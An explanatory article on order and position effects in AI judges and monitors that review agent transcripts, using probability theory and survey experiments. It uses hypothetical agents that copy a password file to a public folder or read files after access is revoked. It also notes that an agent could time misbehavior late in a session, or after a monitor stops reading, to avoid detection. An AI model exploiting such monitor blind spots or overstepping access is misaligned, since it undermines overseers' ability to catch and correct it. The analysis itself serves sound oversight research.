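# Order and primacy effects in AI systems that weigh sequential evidence

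## Order effects and the AI systems that review records

An order effect is a change in a judgment caused only by the order of the material. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied these effects in people for decades. Respondents can answer differently when the order of two questions is switched, and people who hear the same testimony in a different sequence can reach a different verdict. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, show order effects too. This now matters in practice because companies use these models as AI overseers, which read a record of what a person or another AI did and judge whether it was acceptable.

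In a hypothetical example, an AI coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, works through five unrelated tasks on a software project. An AI monitor, which reads agents' transcripts and flags harmful or unauthorized actions, then reviews the log.

| Step | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Renames three test files | Renames three test files |
| 2 | Copies the password file to a public web folder | Corrects spelling in the manual |
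| 3 | Corrects spelling in the manual | Updates the copyright year |
| 4 | Updates the copyright year | Deletes an empty folder |
| 5 | Deletes an empty folder | Copies the password file to a public web folder |
| Verdict | Flagged | Passed |

The chores don't depend on each other, and passwords in a public folder are as exposed at step 5 as at step 2, so at least one of the verdicts is wrong. A current model is unlikely to make this mistake on five lines, but it is more plausible on real transcripts, which can run to thousands of steps.

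A change of verdict is sometimes justified. Suppose the log also held a line in which the project's owner allows the agent to publish the file. The agent acted with authority only if that permission came before the copying, so a monitor that gave the same verdict for either order would be ignoring evidence. Probability theory supplies the standard for telling justified changes of verdict from faulty ones.

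### Primacy, recency and position bias

In a primacy effect, earlier material counts for more, and in a recency effect, later material does. Both terms have two uses. When a model reads evidence, primacy means that the opening entries influence the verdict more than the closing ones. When a model picks among options, primacy means that it favors whichever option comes first, which is how *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses the term. Models can also favor the middle option. In *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model now well out of date, chose among three plain wall colors for a child's room. At its most predictable setting, it chose the middle one every time, whichever color that was.

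A model has position bias when its output depends systematically on where an item appears in its input. Position bias produces order effects, but order effects can also arise without it. For example, a monitor might rate a minor breach as harmless only because a grave one came just before it. Moving the two breaches together to the other end of the log would not change that rating, because it depends on the preceding breach rather than on where the pair appears.

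### How a language model takes in a record

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates text by predicting each token from the ones before it. For each task, it receives a prompt that combines the developer's instructions, the record and the question in one long sequence. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once. For video, software samples frames from the recording, converts each into tokens or something equivalent, and places them in the sequence.

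A prompt has to present facts in some order, even if they have no natural sequence. Whoever writes a prompt with five unrelated facts picks one of 120 possible orders, usually without thinking about it. If the record exceeds the context window, the developer also has to cut it, split it or have a model summarize it, and any event dropped at that stage never reaches the reviewer.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one according to a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software picks the most likely token and the output hardly varies, though Yin and colleagues still saw occasional differences. At temperature one, it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the model may flag a borderline transcript on one run and pass it on the next.

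Many current models also reason before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models taught through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to produce a long internal chain of thought first. This text becomes part of the model's context, so the verdict depends on both the record and the model's own notes on it. The notes could help with a long log, since they can put an early entry next to a late one. They could also make order effects worse if they start from a first impression and the rest of the reasoning justifies it.

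### Telling an order effect from chance

Researchers usually check for order effects with a swap test, in which they give a model the same items in two or more orders and compare its outputs. Shi and colleagues ran this test on judge models, which are language models that score answers or choose the best of several. They gave each judge a question with two candidate answers, then the same prompt with the answers swapped. A judge is consistent if it picks the same answer both times. It shows primacy if it picks whichever answer comes first both times, and recency if it picks whichever comes second.

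Random variation can look like an order effect. Suppose an AI judge picks answer X over answer Y 90 percent of the time, whichever comes first. The judge has no position bias, but a researcher who ran each order once, independently, would see the verdict flip in about 18 percent of such comparisons (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

Two precautions help distinguish position bias from random variation. One is to repeat the identical prompt. Shi and colleagues did this three times for a sample of their queries, at temperature one, and measured repetition stability, which is the share of runs that gave the most common answer to a query, averaged over all queries. A judge that answers A, A, B scores two thirds on that query. They found that the position bias of capable judges was more than random variation. The other precaution is to check the direction of the flips. An unbiased judge's flips should split about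 evenly between the two slots, whereas a judge that consistently prefers one slot flips mostly toward it. Shi and colleagues score direction separately from consistency, on a scale from −1 (every comparison flips toward the first slot) to +1 (every comparison flips toward the second).

A model can choose the first and second options equally often overall and still be biased by their order, because opposite biases can cancel. The models that Yin and colleagues tested favored the first option when both options were good and the second when both were poor. Averaging over good and poor pairs could have produced a net bias near zero and hidden both tendencies.

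### Four things that can change places

Answer options, including the candidate answers shown to a judge model, are the simplest case. A prompt may offer a monitor the choices "acceptable, unacceptable, unclear" or the same choices reversed, and the order is only a convention. Yin and colleagues distinguish a bias toward a position in such a list from a bias toward certain parts of the input regardless of what the tokens there mean. They attribute the second bias to the internal mechanisms a model uses to relate tokens to one another and track their positions. The two are easy to confuse in practice because the first option in a list also comes earlier in the input.

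The order of questions can also affect a review. If a reviewer first answers "Did the agent touch files outside its folder?" and then "Was the run acceptable overall?", its first answer becomes part of the text it uses to answer the second. Similarly, when one prompt contains twenty transcripts to grade, a shocking one at the top can become the standard for grading the other nineteen.

A test result, a customer's complaint and a colleague's statement about the same incident may all bear on a single question. If their order carries no information, statisticians call them exchangeable, and shuffling them should not change the verdict. In other cases the order is part of what happened, as with the owner's permission above.

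Finally, a researcher can move one event within a long record and keep everything else in order. For example, an agent might copy the password file at step 40 of 5,000 in one version and at step 4,900 in another. An agent's later steps usually build on its earlier ones, so the researcher may have to edit the surrounding steps to keep the log coherent. Otherwise, the experiment measures how a monitor handles an incoherent log.

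These differences determine what a remedy can do. A developer can shuffle answer options without changing the meaning, and can often rearrange the questions, but shuffling a transcript makes it a false record of what happened.

### Three ways for a verdict to go wrong

If the AI reviewer flags the password file at step 40 but not at step 4,900, and repeated runs rule out chance, the cause of the difference is still unknown.

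The monitor may have missed the entry, in which case deleting the entry would not have changed its verdict. A researcher can test for this by giving the same model the same log and asking directly whether the agent copied a password file. If the model answers no, it failed to find the entry. A yes is less conclusive, since the model may have found the entry only because the question prompted it to look.

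The monitor may also notice the entry but give it the wrong weight. In its written reasoning, it mentions the copied file but calls it a minor lapse at the end of a careful session and passes the run, even though it flagged the same act at step 40. Better search would not fix this. In other records, no single entry is damning, and the verdict depends on how the monitor weighs the entries together. OpenAI describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, though the conversation as a whole can make it clear.

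The remaining possibility is that the model favors a position regardless of its content. A judge does this if it keeps choosing the first of two identical answers, and a monitor does this if it names the last step as the most suspicious in log after log, including harmless ones.

The harm a favored position does depends on whether the model had a preference for it to override. Yin and colleagues separate tie-breaking, where the model has no preference and falls back on a position, from distortion, where the position overturns a preference. In their made-up example, option *a* is worth 5 to the model, option *b* is worth 5.1, and standing first adds 0.2. At temperature zero, *a* wins when it comes first (5.2 against 5.1) and *b* wins when it comes first (5.3 against 5). Each option wins half the time across the two orders, just as it would if the model were indifferent.

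Random noise reveals the difference. If the noise shifts the value of the first option by anything from −0.4 to +0.4, with every amount equally likely, *a* wins from the first position with probability 0.625 and *b* with probability 0.875. Across both orders, *b* wins 62.5 percent of the time, so the model did prefer *b*, but the fixed order hid the preference. Yin and colleagues call this kind of preference fragile.

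They found real cases of it. They tested three models on wall colors at four quality levels, for a total of twelve combinations. At temperature zero, the model chose the same position at least 98 percent of the time in every combination. At temperature one, eight of the twelve showed a statistically significant preference for one color over the other. All three models are small by present standards, so the proportion may not hold for current reviewers, but the method can be used on any model whose temperature the researcher can set. The results are also a reason not to dismiss order effects as harmless, arbitrary choices between equal options.

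### Who relies on AI reviewers

Developers began using judge models because human assessment is slow and expensive. Shi and colleagues write that it remains the gold standard for what people prefer but does not scale to large evaluations. Developers use judges to compare models and also to train them, where the judge's score can serve as the reward. A judge's bias distorts rankings in an evaluation, and in training the model may also learn to produce whatever the judge favors.

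AI monitors, which read what agents have done, are now the main oversight of agents deployed inside AI companies and are often built from the developer's own internal models, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026). OpenAI has published the most about its monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical state), a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and a human response. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company said in November it monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, internal monitoring of that model covers full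 trajectories, including chains of thought, and can page people who are able to stop the work.

At that volume, no one reads more than a small fraction of the records, and a layered system depends heavily on its early layers. If a later layer opens only the cases that an earlier one flagged, it will never see the cases that the earlier one missed.

A model might review video the same way it reviews a log, for example by searching a warehouse recording for a safety violation or an exam recording for cheating. The event may last two seconds in an hour of footage, so software that samples one frame every ten seconds may leave it out of the model's input.

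A monitor's detection rate is how often it flags records that contain a harmful action. Its false positive rate is how often it flags harmless records. Judging a monitor's performance requires both rates, since a monitor that flagged every record would have a perfect detection rate.

Either number can conceal an order effect. If a monitor catches 95 percent of harmful actions in the first half of a transcript and 65 percent in the second, and harmful actions are equally common in both halves, its overall detection rate is 80 percent. That figure doesn't show that most of the misses are in the second half, or that an agent could improve its chances of avoiding detection by waiting until then to act.

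Lowering the threshold for a flag would recover some of the late misses but also produce more false alarms. Suppose one record in a thousand is harmful, and the monitor detects 80 percent of harmful records with a false positive rate of 1 percent. Out of 100,000 records, it flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the harmless ones, so about one flag in thirteen is correct. If the lower threshold doubles the false positive rate, reviewers have another 999 false alarms to read and at most 20 more harmful records to find.

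Order effects can also distort comparisons between models, because developers use flags to measure misbehavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of its three methods, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference in behavior. But a smaller gap could arise between two models that misbehave equally often if one tends to do so late in a session and the monitor reads late entries less reliably.

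## When the order of evidence should change a verdict

A monitor that gives late entries less weight is making an error only if those entries should have counted as much as the early ones. Probability theory shows how much each item should change a belief, and when the order of the items should make no difference to the final belief.

### Adding up evidence

The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 80 percent corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, then takes a single multiplication:

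odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper from the Second World War, called it the factor and illustrated it with made-up statistics. One man in five dies of heart failure, which gives odds of 1 to 4. Two thirds of those men die in bed, against a quarter of other men, so learning that a man died in bed multiplies the odds by 8/3. Learning that his father died of heart failure multiplies them by 2.4, and learning that his bedroom was on the ground floor multiplies them by 10. The three facts bring the odds to 16 to 1.

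Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the facts lead to odds of 16 to 1 whichever comes first. Turing had to assume that the facts are conditionally independent, meaning that among men who died of heart failure, those with a ground-floor bedroom are no more likely than the rest to have died in bed, and that the same holds among men who died of something else.

Turing worked with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. He scored each piece of evidence in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of its factor. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, three roughly double them, and evidence against a claim has a negative score. Death in bed scores 4.3 decibans, the father's death 3.8 and the bedroom 10. Adding these and subtracting 6 for the starting odds leaves about 12, which is 16 to 1 again.

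The same arithmetic shows how an order effect can change a verdict. Suppose a monitor is judging whether an agent exceeded its authority, and starts from even odds. A customer's complaint is four times as probable if the agent exceeded its authority as if it didn't (+6 decibans). A colleague's statement in the agent's defense is half as probable if the agent exceeded its authority as if it didn't (−3 decibans). The correct total is +3 decibans, or a 67 percent probability that the agent exceeded its authority. But this monitor has a primacy effect and gives the second item it reads only half its weight in decibans.

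| Case | Complaint | Statement | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight, either order | +6 | −3 | +3 | 67% |
| Primacy, complaint first | +6 | −1.5 | +4.5 | 74% |
| Primacy, statement first | +3 | −3 | 0 | 50% |

A monitor that flags anything above 70 percent would flag the agent in one order, at 74 percent, and pass it in the other, at 50 percent. A recency effect of the same size, with half weight for the first item, would swap the two figures.

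The gap between the two orders is 4.5 decibans whatever the starting odds. That is 24 percentage points if the starting odds are even, but less than 0.2 if only one record in a thousand is harmful, so a test that reports percentages can miss an equally strong bias. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) had models judge biological hypotheses from a series of experimental results and measured each change of belief in decibans. They apply the same standard to the models, that reordering the same evidence should not change the result if stated probabilities behave like beliefs.

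### Evidence that overlaps

Items in a real record often depend on one another. For example, an engineer's email may quote an alert from a security scanner. If the alert is worth 6 decibans, a monitor that reads it first should give it all 6 and the email none. A monitor that reads the email first should do the reverse. The first item moves the belief more in either order, which looks like a primacy effect, but the total is still 6 decibans.

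For any two items of evidence A and B, the probability of both on a given hypothesis is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. It is also the probability of B times the probability of A given B. The order can therefore affect how much each item should shift a monitor's belief, but not how much the two should shift it in total. To find an error, a researcher has to compare the monitor's final beliefs after it has read the same material in both orders.

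Strictly, items are exchangeable when every ordering of them is equally probable, so they need not be independent. If you draw two cards without replacement from a deck of six blue and four orange cards, the first draw changes the chances for the second, but blue then orange (6/10 × 4/9) is as likely as orange then blue (4/10 × 6/9). Someone trying to infer the deck's contents would learn nothing from which color came first. Evidence in a case file is exchangeable if its order would be just as likely whether or not the agent had done wrong. *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, a theory of belief revision for people who lack a full probability model, includes a similar requirement as an axiom, but only for pieces of information that neither reinforce nor contradict each other.

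### Event order and reading order

An agent's log often fails this condition, as in the earlier case of the owner's permission to publish a file. An agent that reads a file after an administrator revokes its access has also broken a rule, but it may have done nothing wrong if it read the file before then.

What matters here is event order, the order in which things happened. Reading order is the order in which the overseer sees them. Timestamps make it possible to change one without the other:

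| Reading order, top to bottom | What happened first | Did the agent break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 administrator revokes access; 10:05 agent reads file | Revocation | Yes |
| 10:05 agent reads file; 10:00 administrator revokes access | Revocation | Yes |
| 10:00 agent reads file; 10:05 administrator revokes access | Reading | No |
| 10:05 administrator revokes access; 10:00 agent reads file | Reading | No |

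A sound overseer's verdict follows the middle column. Without the times, the overseer has only the reading order to tell it what happened first.

Timestamps can be misleading because software may log an event some time after it happens. The agent may also have learned of the revocation only at 10:07, in which case it had no way to know the file was closed when it read it at 10:05. An overseer judging intent needs the order in which the agent received its information, which may differ from both the order of events and the order of timestamps.

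Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, raise a difficulty for anyone who says that the order of evidence should not matter. A child sees her mother laugh and then scowl. If the child's evidence is two experiences, each with a time attached, then their order is part of the evidence. Horne and Livengood leave the question open. It is hard to separate the evidence from its order in memories. This is easier in a log because the times are written down, so a researcher can reorder the lines without changing the times.

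The order in which people pass on a report can also matter. Phillips and Hahn (2025), in *Order Effects in Evidence Chains*, studied hearsay, in which one witness repeats what another said. Under Bayes' rule, swapping two witnesses of different reliability can change how strongly the final report supports a conclusion. In their experiment, 49 percent of lay reasoners wrongly concluded that the order made no difference, and only about a quarter correctly picked the order that gave stronger evidence.

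The order in which AI models pass on evidence can affect how much weight the final report deserves. Suppose one model reads a log and reports to a second, and an overseer sees only the second model's report. Model A reports 90 percent of breaches and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of harmless cases. Model B reports 60 percent of breaches and never raises a false alarm. The second model treats the first's report as it would the log, with the same error rates. With A first, the overseer receives a breach report for 54 percent of breaches and 6 percent of harmless cases, a likelihood ratio of 9. With B first, the figures are 58 and 10 percent, and the ratio falls to 5.8 because B can't filter out A's false alarms. The overseer should therefore give a breach report more weight when A comes first.

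### What a sound overseer should satisfy

Two requirements follow. The first is that an overseer should reach the same verdict on independent documents whatever order it reads them in, provided their timestamps stay in place. Changing the reading order doesn't change how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. This also holds for documents that overlap, like the alert and the email, but independent ones make a cleaner test because each makes sense on its own and shuffling doesn't break phrases such as "the file mentioned above".

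The second requirement is that an overseer should reach the same verdict on an event and its relevant context wherever they appear in a long record. A routine step that is equally likely in harmful and harmless sessions has a likelihood ratio of 1, or 0 decibans. Four thousand such steps also add up to 0, so moving a harmful act from before them to after them doesn't change the total.

When a researcher moves an event to another point in a session, its context has to move too, in the same order relative to the event. In the access example, that context is the revocation and any later line restoring access. The surrounding steps also have to be neutral, and position must carry no information. Suppose past cases show that agents copy files deliberately twice as often in the second half of a session as in the first, while accidental copying is spread evenly. A late copy is then 3 decibans stronger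 as evidence of intent than an early one, and a monitor with this information should treat it as somewhat more suspicious. The researcher can avoid this problem by asking whether a plainly forbidden act occurred, because the answer does not depend on what usually happens late in a session.

An overseer can meet both requirements and still be inaccurate. For example, one that passes every record meets both. In the earlier example, a monitor that gave each item half its proper weight would reach 59 percent in either order, but the correct answer is 67 percent.

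### The case for rational order effects

Wang, Zhang and Johnson (1999), in *Order Effects in Human Belief Revision*, accept that Bayes' rule does not allow for order effects but dispute that the effects are simply a bias. They argue that a belief also has a degree of confidence, which depends on how much experience the belief is based on. People in their tactical decision task showed recency effects at first, but these disappeared with practice. Their computer model, built on principles they considered rational, behaved the same way.

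The problem with this argument is that ordinary probability theory can also represent low confidence, and it produces no order effect. Suppose someone knows nothing about a tool's success rate and considers every rate equally likely. One success raises their estimate of the chance that the next trial succeeds from 1/2 to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3. But after one success and one failure, in either order, the estimate is 1/2 again. Low confidence therefore justifies larger changes after each trial, but not a final estimate that depends on the order of the trials.

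Another defense of order effects is that the world changes. Schlottmann (2018), in *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series*, calls them non-normative for independent information but suggests that they may be useful rules of thumb. Settling on an opinion early is efficient when information is often redundant, while the newest information deserves more weight when things may have changed.

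If an agent's permissions may have changed since last week, an overseer should give today's message about them more weight than last week's. This holds even if last week's message is at the bottom of the file and the overseer reads it last. Trusting whichever message it reads last works only when the file is in chronological order.

A monitor that stops reading once it is confident saves computing time, which may be a sensible trade when the later entries mostly repeat the earlier ones. However, stopping early can make the verdict depend on the order of the entries in a way that the evidence does not justify. It is also riskier in oversight than in everyday life, because an agent that knows when the monitor stops reading can wait until then to misbehave.

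Early items can also change how a reader should interpret later ones. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes models in which a source's reliability affects the weight of its message, and the message is also evidence about the source. For example, a person who asserts that the Earth is flat becomes less believable on other subjects.

Suppose an overseer starts at even odds on whether an agent deleted some backups, and a witness is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable witness accuses the agent with probability 0.9 if it deleted them and 0.1 if it did not. An unreliable witness accuses it half the time whether or not it did. The same witness also makes an absurd claim about something else, which a reliable witness would make with probability 0.1 and an unreliable one with probability 0.4. If the overseer hears the absurd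 claim first, it lowers its probability that the witness is reliable from 50 to 20 percent, and the accusation then raises its probability that the agent deleted the backups from 50 to 58 percent. If it hears the accusation first, it raises that probability to 70 percent. The absurd claim should then make it discount the earlier accusation and lower the probability to 58 percent.

An overseer that fixes the weight of each statement when it first reads it stays at 70, and this failure to revise earlier weights causes the order effect. *Knowledge through social networks* describes a related shortcut, in which a person with no other information about a source judges its reliability by how plausible its claim seems at the time. An overseer that uses this shortcut and already suspects an agent will trust the next accuser and doubt the next defender. Whichever side speaks first then gains an advantage,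 unless the overseer reassesses all the sources together at the end.

Horne and Livengood separate this kind of learning from a true ordering effect. They use the term "updating effect" for differences that appear when the researcher asks for a judgment partway through, when people who saw different items first have received different information. They argue that such an effect is not by itself a reason to call a judgment unreliable. An estimate of 70 percent is reasonable for a monitor that has read only the accusation, but it is an error if the monitor still gives that estimate after reading everything.

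The standard also assumes that the overseer starts from one definite belief. The overseer might instead hold several candidate probabilities and drop those that fit the early evidence badly. Later evidence could not then bring a dropped candidate back. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) finds that a rule of this kind typically produces a primacy effect. Some theorists avoid the problem by having the reasoner return to the original set of candidates whenever new information arrives.

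An order effect is easiest to justify when somebody chose the reading order for a reason. A search tool may put the most relevant document first, and an agent summarizing its own work may leave an embarrassing failure until last. A reader may then treat position as evidence. This justification disappears if a researcher shuffled the documents at random and told the model so. If the model was not told, some apparent bias may reflect a reasonable guess about how people arrange documents.

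### Carrying a belief forward

An overseer that reads a long record in segments might keep only a running score. Whether this is safe depends on a second property of Bayes' rule, which *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) calls prior sufficiency, meaning that the current belief contains everything from past signals that is needed for the next update. In the paper's example, a manager judges two new hires with identical references. Each does one task well and one badly, in opposite orders, and order independence requires the manager to end with the same belief about both. Prior sufficiency applies when the manager holds the same belief about a new hire and a long-serving worker. If both do well on the next task, the manager's belief about each should move by the same amount.

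The complaint and the statement from earlier show that a reader can violate either property without the other:

| How the monitor combines the two items | Complaint first | Statement first | Order independent? | Prior sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds both at full weight | 67% | 67% | Yes | Yes |
| Halves its running total before adding each new item | 50% | 74% | No | Yes |
| Adds both, then increases the total by half because there are two items | 74% | 74% | Yes | No |
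| Gives half weight to the second item read | 74% | 50% | No | No |

The monitor in the second row needs only its current belief and the new item to update its belief, like a reader in the belief-adjustment model that psychologists apply to people. A swap test would detect its error, but would miss that of the monitor in the third row, which overstates the evidence every time.

Sarnoff tested both properties in people. Participants saw four cards drawn from one of two decks and stated the probability of each deck after every card. They also did one-card tasks in which she gave them a starting probability, so she could compare beliefs they had formed themselves with the same probabilities supplied to them. Only a quarter to a third showed order dependence, mostly by overreacting when the last card contradicted the earlier ones. Testing only for order effects would therefore have found no problem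 in most participants, but prior sufficiency failed across the whole sample. When the fourth card did not conflict with the earlier ones, final beliefs were on average 6.9 percentage points higher than in the matching one-card task if the cards were weak evidence, and 13.6 points higher if they were strong.

Many people seem to distrust their own earlier estimates. In *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics?*, Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026) let participants choose between working from their earlier estimate and looking at the original signals again. When a new signal was due, 68 percent preferred to look again. Of these, 76 percent would have accepted the correct Bayesian figure instead, so most had no general objection to a summary. The preference was related to confidence but not to skill, as people who chose to look again were no more likely than others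 to do better that way.

Both experiments used conditionally independent signals, for which a correct score is enough. A score may not be enough for an agent log. Suppose the administrator revokes access in the second segment of a log and the agent reads the file in the ninth. Each event is harmless on its own and adds 0 decibans, so a monitor that carries forward only a score will miss the breach. To catch it, the monitor has to keep a record that access ended at 10:00 or reread the second segment.

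## Survey experiments on the order of questions and answers

Probability theory specifies when the order of evidence should not change a verdict. Survey researchers have measured how far people depart from a simpler standard, that a question should get the same answer wherever it appears. In *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, Smith counted nearly 100 studies of order effects, most of them split-ballot experiments.

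### How a split-ballot experiment isolates order

In a split-ballot experiment, researchers divide a sample at random and give each part a different version of a question. To study order, they keep the wording the same and change only the order of the questions or answers.

If a polling firm randomly assigns people to hear one order or the reverse, the two groups differ only by chance, and the firm can calculate how large a gap in the answers chance is likely to produce. With 450 people in each group and opinion evenly divided, chance produces a gap of more than 6.5 percentage points about one time in twenty, so a larger gap is good evidence that the order changed the answers. If the firm instead used one order for its morning calls and the reverse for its evening calls, a gap might come from differences between the people, since those with daytime jobs mostly answer in the evening.

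Researchers can't easily show one person both orders, because the person may remember their first answer and repeat it. A survey that shows each person only one order measures only the net shift across a group, in which opposite biases can cancel out. A language model retains nothing between separate prompts, so a swap test can give the same model both orders.

### A list of thirteen qualities

In 1984, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a national survey of US adults, handed respondents a card listing 13 qualities of a child and asked which three were the most desirable. Two thirds of the sample saw the standard list and one third saw it in reverse. These are some of the results for the 905 and 446 people who gave complete answers:

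| Quality | Place on standard list | Place on reversed list | Chosen, standard list | Chosen, reversed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1 | 13 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Honest | 3 | 11 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Good sense and judgment | 5 | 9 | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Considerate of others | 11 | 3 | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Good student | 13 | 1 | 6.5% | 16.4% |

This primacy effect was strong, adding up to 17 points to a quality near the top of the card. It also changed the ranking, with good manners fifth in the standard group and eleventh in the reversed group, although honesty came first in both.

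The interviewers then asked for the three least important qualities, and the effect almost vanished. Only good manners shifted significantly. By then the respondents had been through the list once and had three fewer qualities to consider.

The effect was strongest among people with less schooling and a smaller vocabulary. All six qualities at the two ends of the list shifted significantly among people with at most a high school education and no more than six right answers on a ten-word test, compared with only one among people with some college and a higher score. This is partly because the sample of college-educated people was smaller, but most of the shifts were also larger in the less educated group.

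The assignment wasn't perfectly random, since the people who saw the standard list were better educated on average. This probably made the effect look smaller than it was, because better-educated people tend to value consideration more and manners less, which partly offset the advantage the standard list gave to manners.

### Settling for an acceptable answer

Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, explains such results by satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough. To find the best answer, a respondent has to interpret the question, search memory, combine what comes to mind into a judgment, and match that judgment to one of the options. In weak satisficing, the respondent takes all four steps less carefully and may choose the first acceptable option. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips the search and the judgment and picks something that looks safe, such as "don't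 know". Krosnick expects more satisficing when the question is hard and when the respondent has less ability or motivation.

The direction of the effect depends on how people receive the list. Reading the options on a card produces primacy, a bias toward the early options. Readers start at the top and tend to look for reasons in favor of each option, and because survey options are usually reasonable, they soon find one. By the later options, they are tired or still thinking about the earlier ones, and may have stopped reading.

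When an interviewer reads the options aloud, respondents have no time to think about the first option before they hear the second. The last option is still in short-term memory when the interviewer pauses for an answer, so respondents think about it most. This usually produces a recency effect, in which respondents choose an option more often when it comes last.

Past experiments fit this account well. In Krosnick's review, every study of written lists that found an order effect found primacy, and nearly all the effects in spoken lists were recency effects. Rating scales, such as those from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", are an exception, since two studies found primacy even when interviewers read the scale aloud. Krosnick suggests that many people would accept a range of points on a scale and choose the first acceptable one they hear.

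One experiment, which Krosnick himself worked on, fits the satisficing explanation less well. If people satisfice because they don't care enough to think, order effects should be larger among those who find a topic unimportant, but the experiment found no such difference, nor one between people who were more and less certain of their opinions. The evidence for satisficing is also mostly indirect, since researchers infer how respondents think from who shows order effects and when. The inference is weaker still for a language model, which may favor the first option without saving effort and doesn't have the limits of human short-term memory.

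### Recency over the telephone

Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) tested the prediction for spoken lists in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, using 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000. Each question had two options, and a random half of the respondents heard the options in reverse order.

On average, an option received 2.19 percentage points more support when it came last than when it came first. If opinion were evenly divided, the result would therefore be about 51 to 49 in favor of whichever option came last. A statistically significant recency effect appeared in 19.2 percent of the experiments. A significant primacy effect appeared in 1.8 percent, which is no more than chance would produce.

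Order may also have made a difference in the other 79 percent, but one too small to detect. The experiments had 853 respondents on average, enough to detect a shift of about 7 points on an evenly divided question but not one of 2 or 3. The average shift is a better guide to the size of the effect than the count of significant results.

Harder questions produced more recency. Holbrook and colleagues scored difficulty from 0 to 1, using the number of sentences, the words per sentence and the letters per word. Each 0.1 increase in the score went with about 1.8 points more recency. Options that were full sentences showed 1.9 points more recency than single-word options. The average shift was also larger among people with less education, at 2.9 points for those who had not finished high school, 2.6 for high school graduates and 0.6 for people with some college.

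Recency was also larger late in the interview. Each additional earlier question was associated with 0.03 points more recency, or about 1.5 points for every 50 questions. But there was no such trend among the 285 experiments that came after 20 or fewer questions, so the effect of placement seems to depend on long interviews.

The evidence on difficulty and placement is weaker than the evidence for the basic result, because Gallup randomized the order of the options but not the difficulty of the questions or their place in the interview. Pollsters may keep certain topics for the end, and the analysis adjusted for question wording but not topic.

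A small net effect can hide biases in opposite directions. Holbrook and colleagues found that recency was 1.5 points weaker when a question seemed complete before the options were given, as in "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?", than when it began with words like "Which of the following". Respondents may have thought harder about questions that seemed complete, or some may have favored the first option and others the last, so that the two biases canceled out. The researchers could not tell which had happened.

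### When one question changes the answer to the next

An earlier question can push a later answer in either direction. In a contrast effect, the later item seems more different from the earlier one than it otherwise would. For example, a monitor might rate a minor breach as harmless because it has just read about a grave one. In an assimilation effect, the later item seems more similar to the earlier one, so the monitor would rate the minor breach as more serious than if it had read about that breach alone.

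The best-known example of a contrast comes from Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who asked about 600 Americans two questions in 1979, reversing the order for about half of them. One was whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. The other was whether a woman should be able to get one if there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Support in the married woman's case was 60.7 percent when that question came first and 48.1 percent when it came second. Support in the case of a defect was 84.0 percent when that question came first and 83.0 percent when it came second.

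Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated the experiment with 14 samples in 12 countries. Support for the married woman again fell in every country except Japan, though the drop was only marginally significant in one of the two US samples. This makes the finding one of the most reliable in the field, but researchers still dispute its cause.

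One explanation is perceptual contrast, in which wanting no more children seems a weak reason beside a serious birth defect. Another is subtraction, in which respondents who have just answered a question about birth defects assume that the next question is about other cases, and so leave out one of the better reasons a woman might have.

Subtraction should affect only people who regard a birth defect as a good reason for abortion, since the others have nothing to leave out. But when Smith split Schuman and Presser's respondents by their answer to the birth-defect question, support for allowing the married woman an abortion fell by about 13 points in both groups. Only 99 people opposed abortion for a birth defect, so the figure for them is imprecise.

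Results from Denmark, Norway and Sweden are also hard to explain by contrast. People there approved of both reasons about equally often when each came first, yet support for the married woman fell by 3 to 11 points when that question came second. Stark and colleagues take this as a challenge to both explanations. It may not rule out contrast, because people who answer yes to both questions can still find one reason much stronger than the other.

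Assimilation can be much larger. In 1948, 37 percent of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist reporters, but 73 percent said so when they had first answered whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. The usual explanation is that people who have claimed a right for their own side feel obliged by a norm of fairness to grant it to the other.

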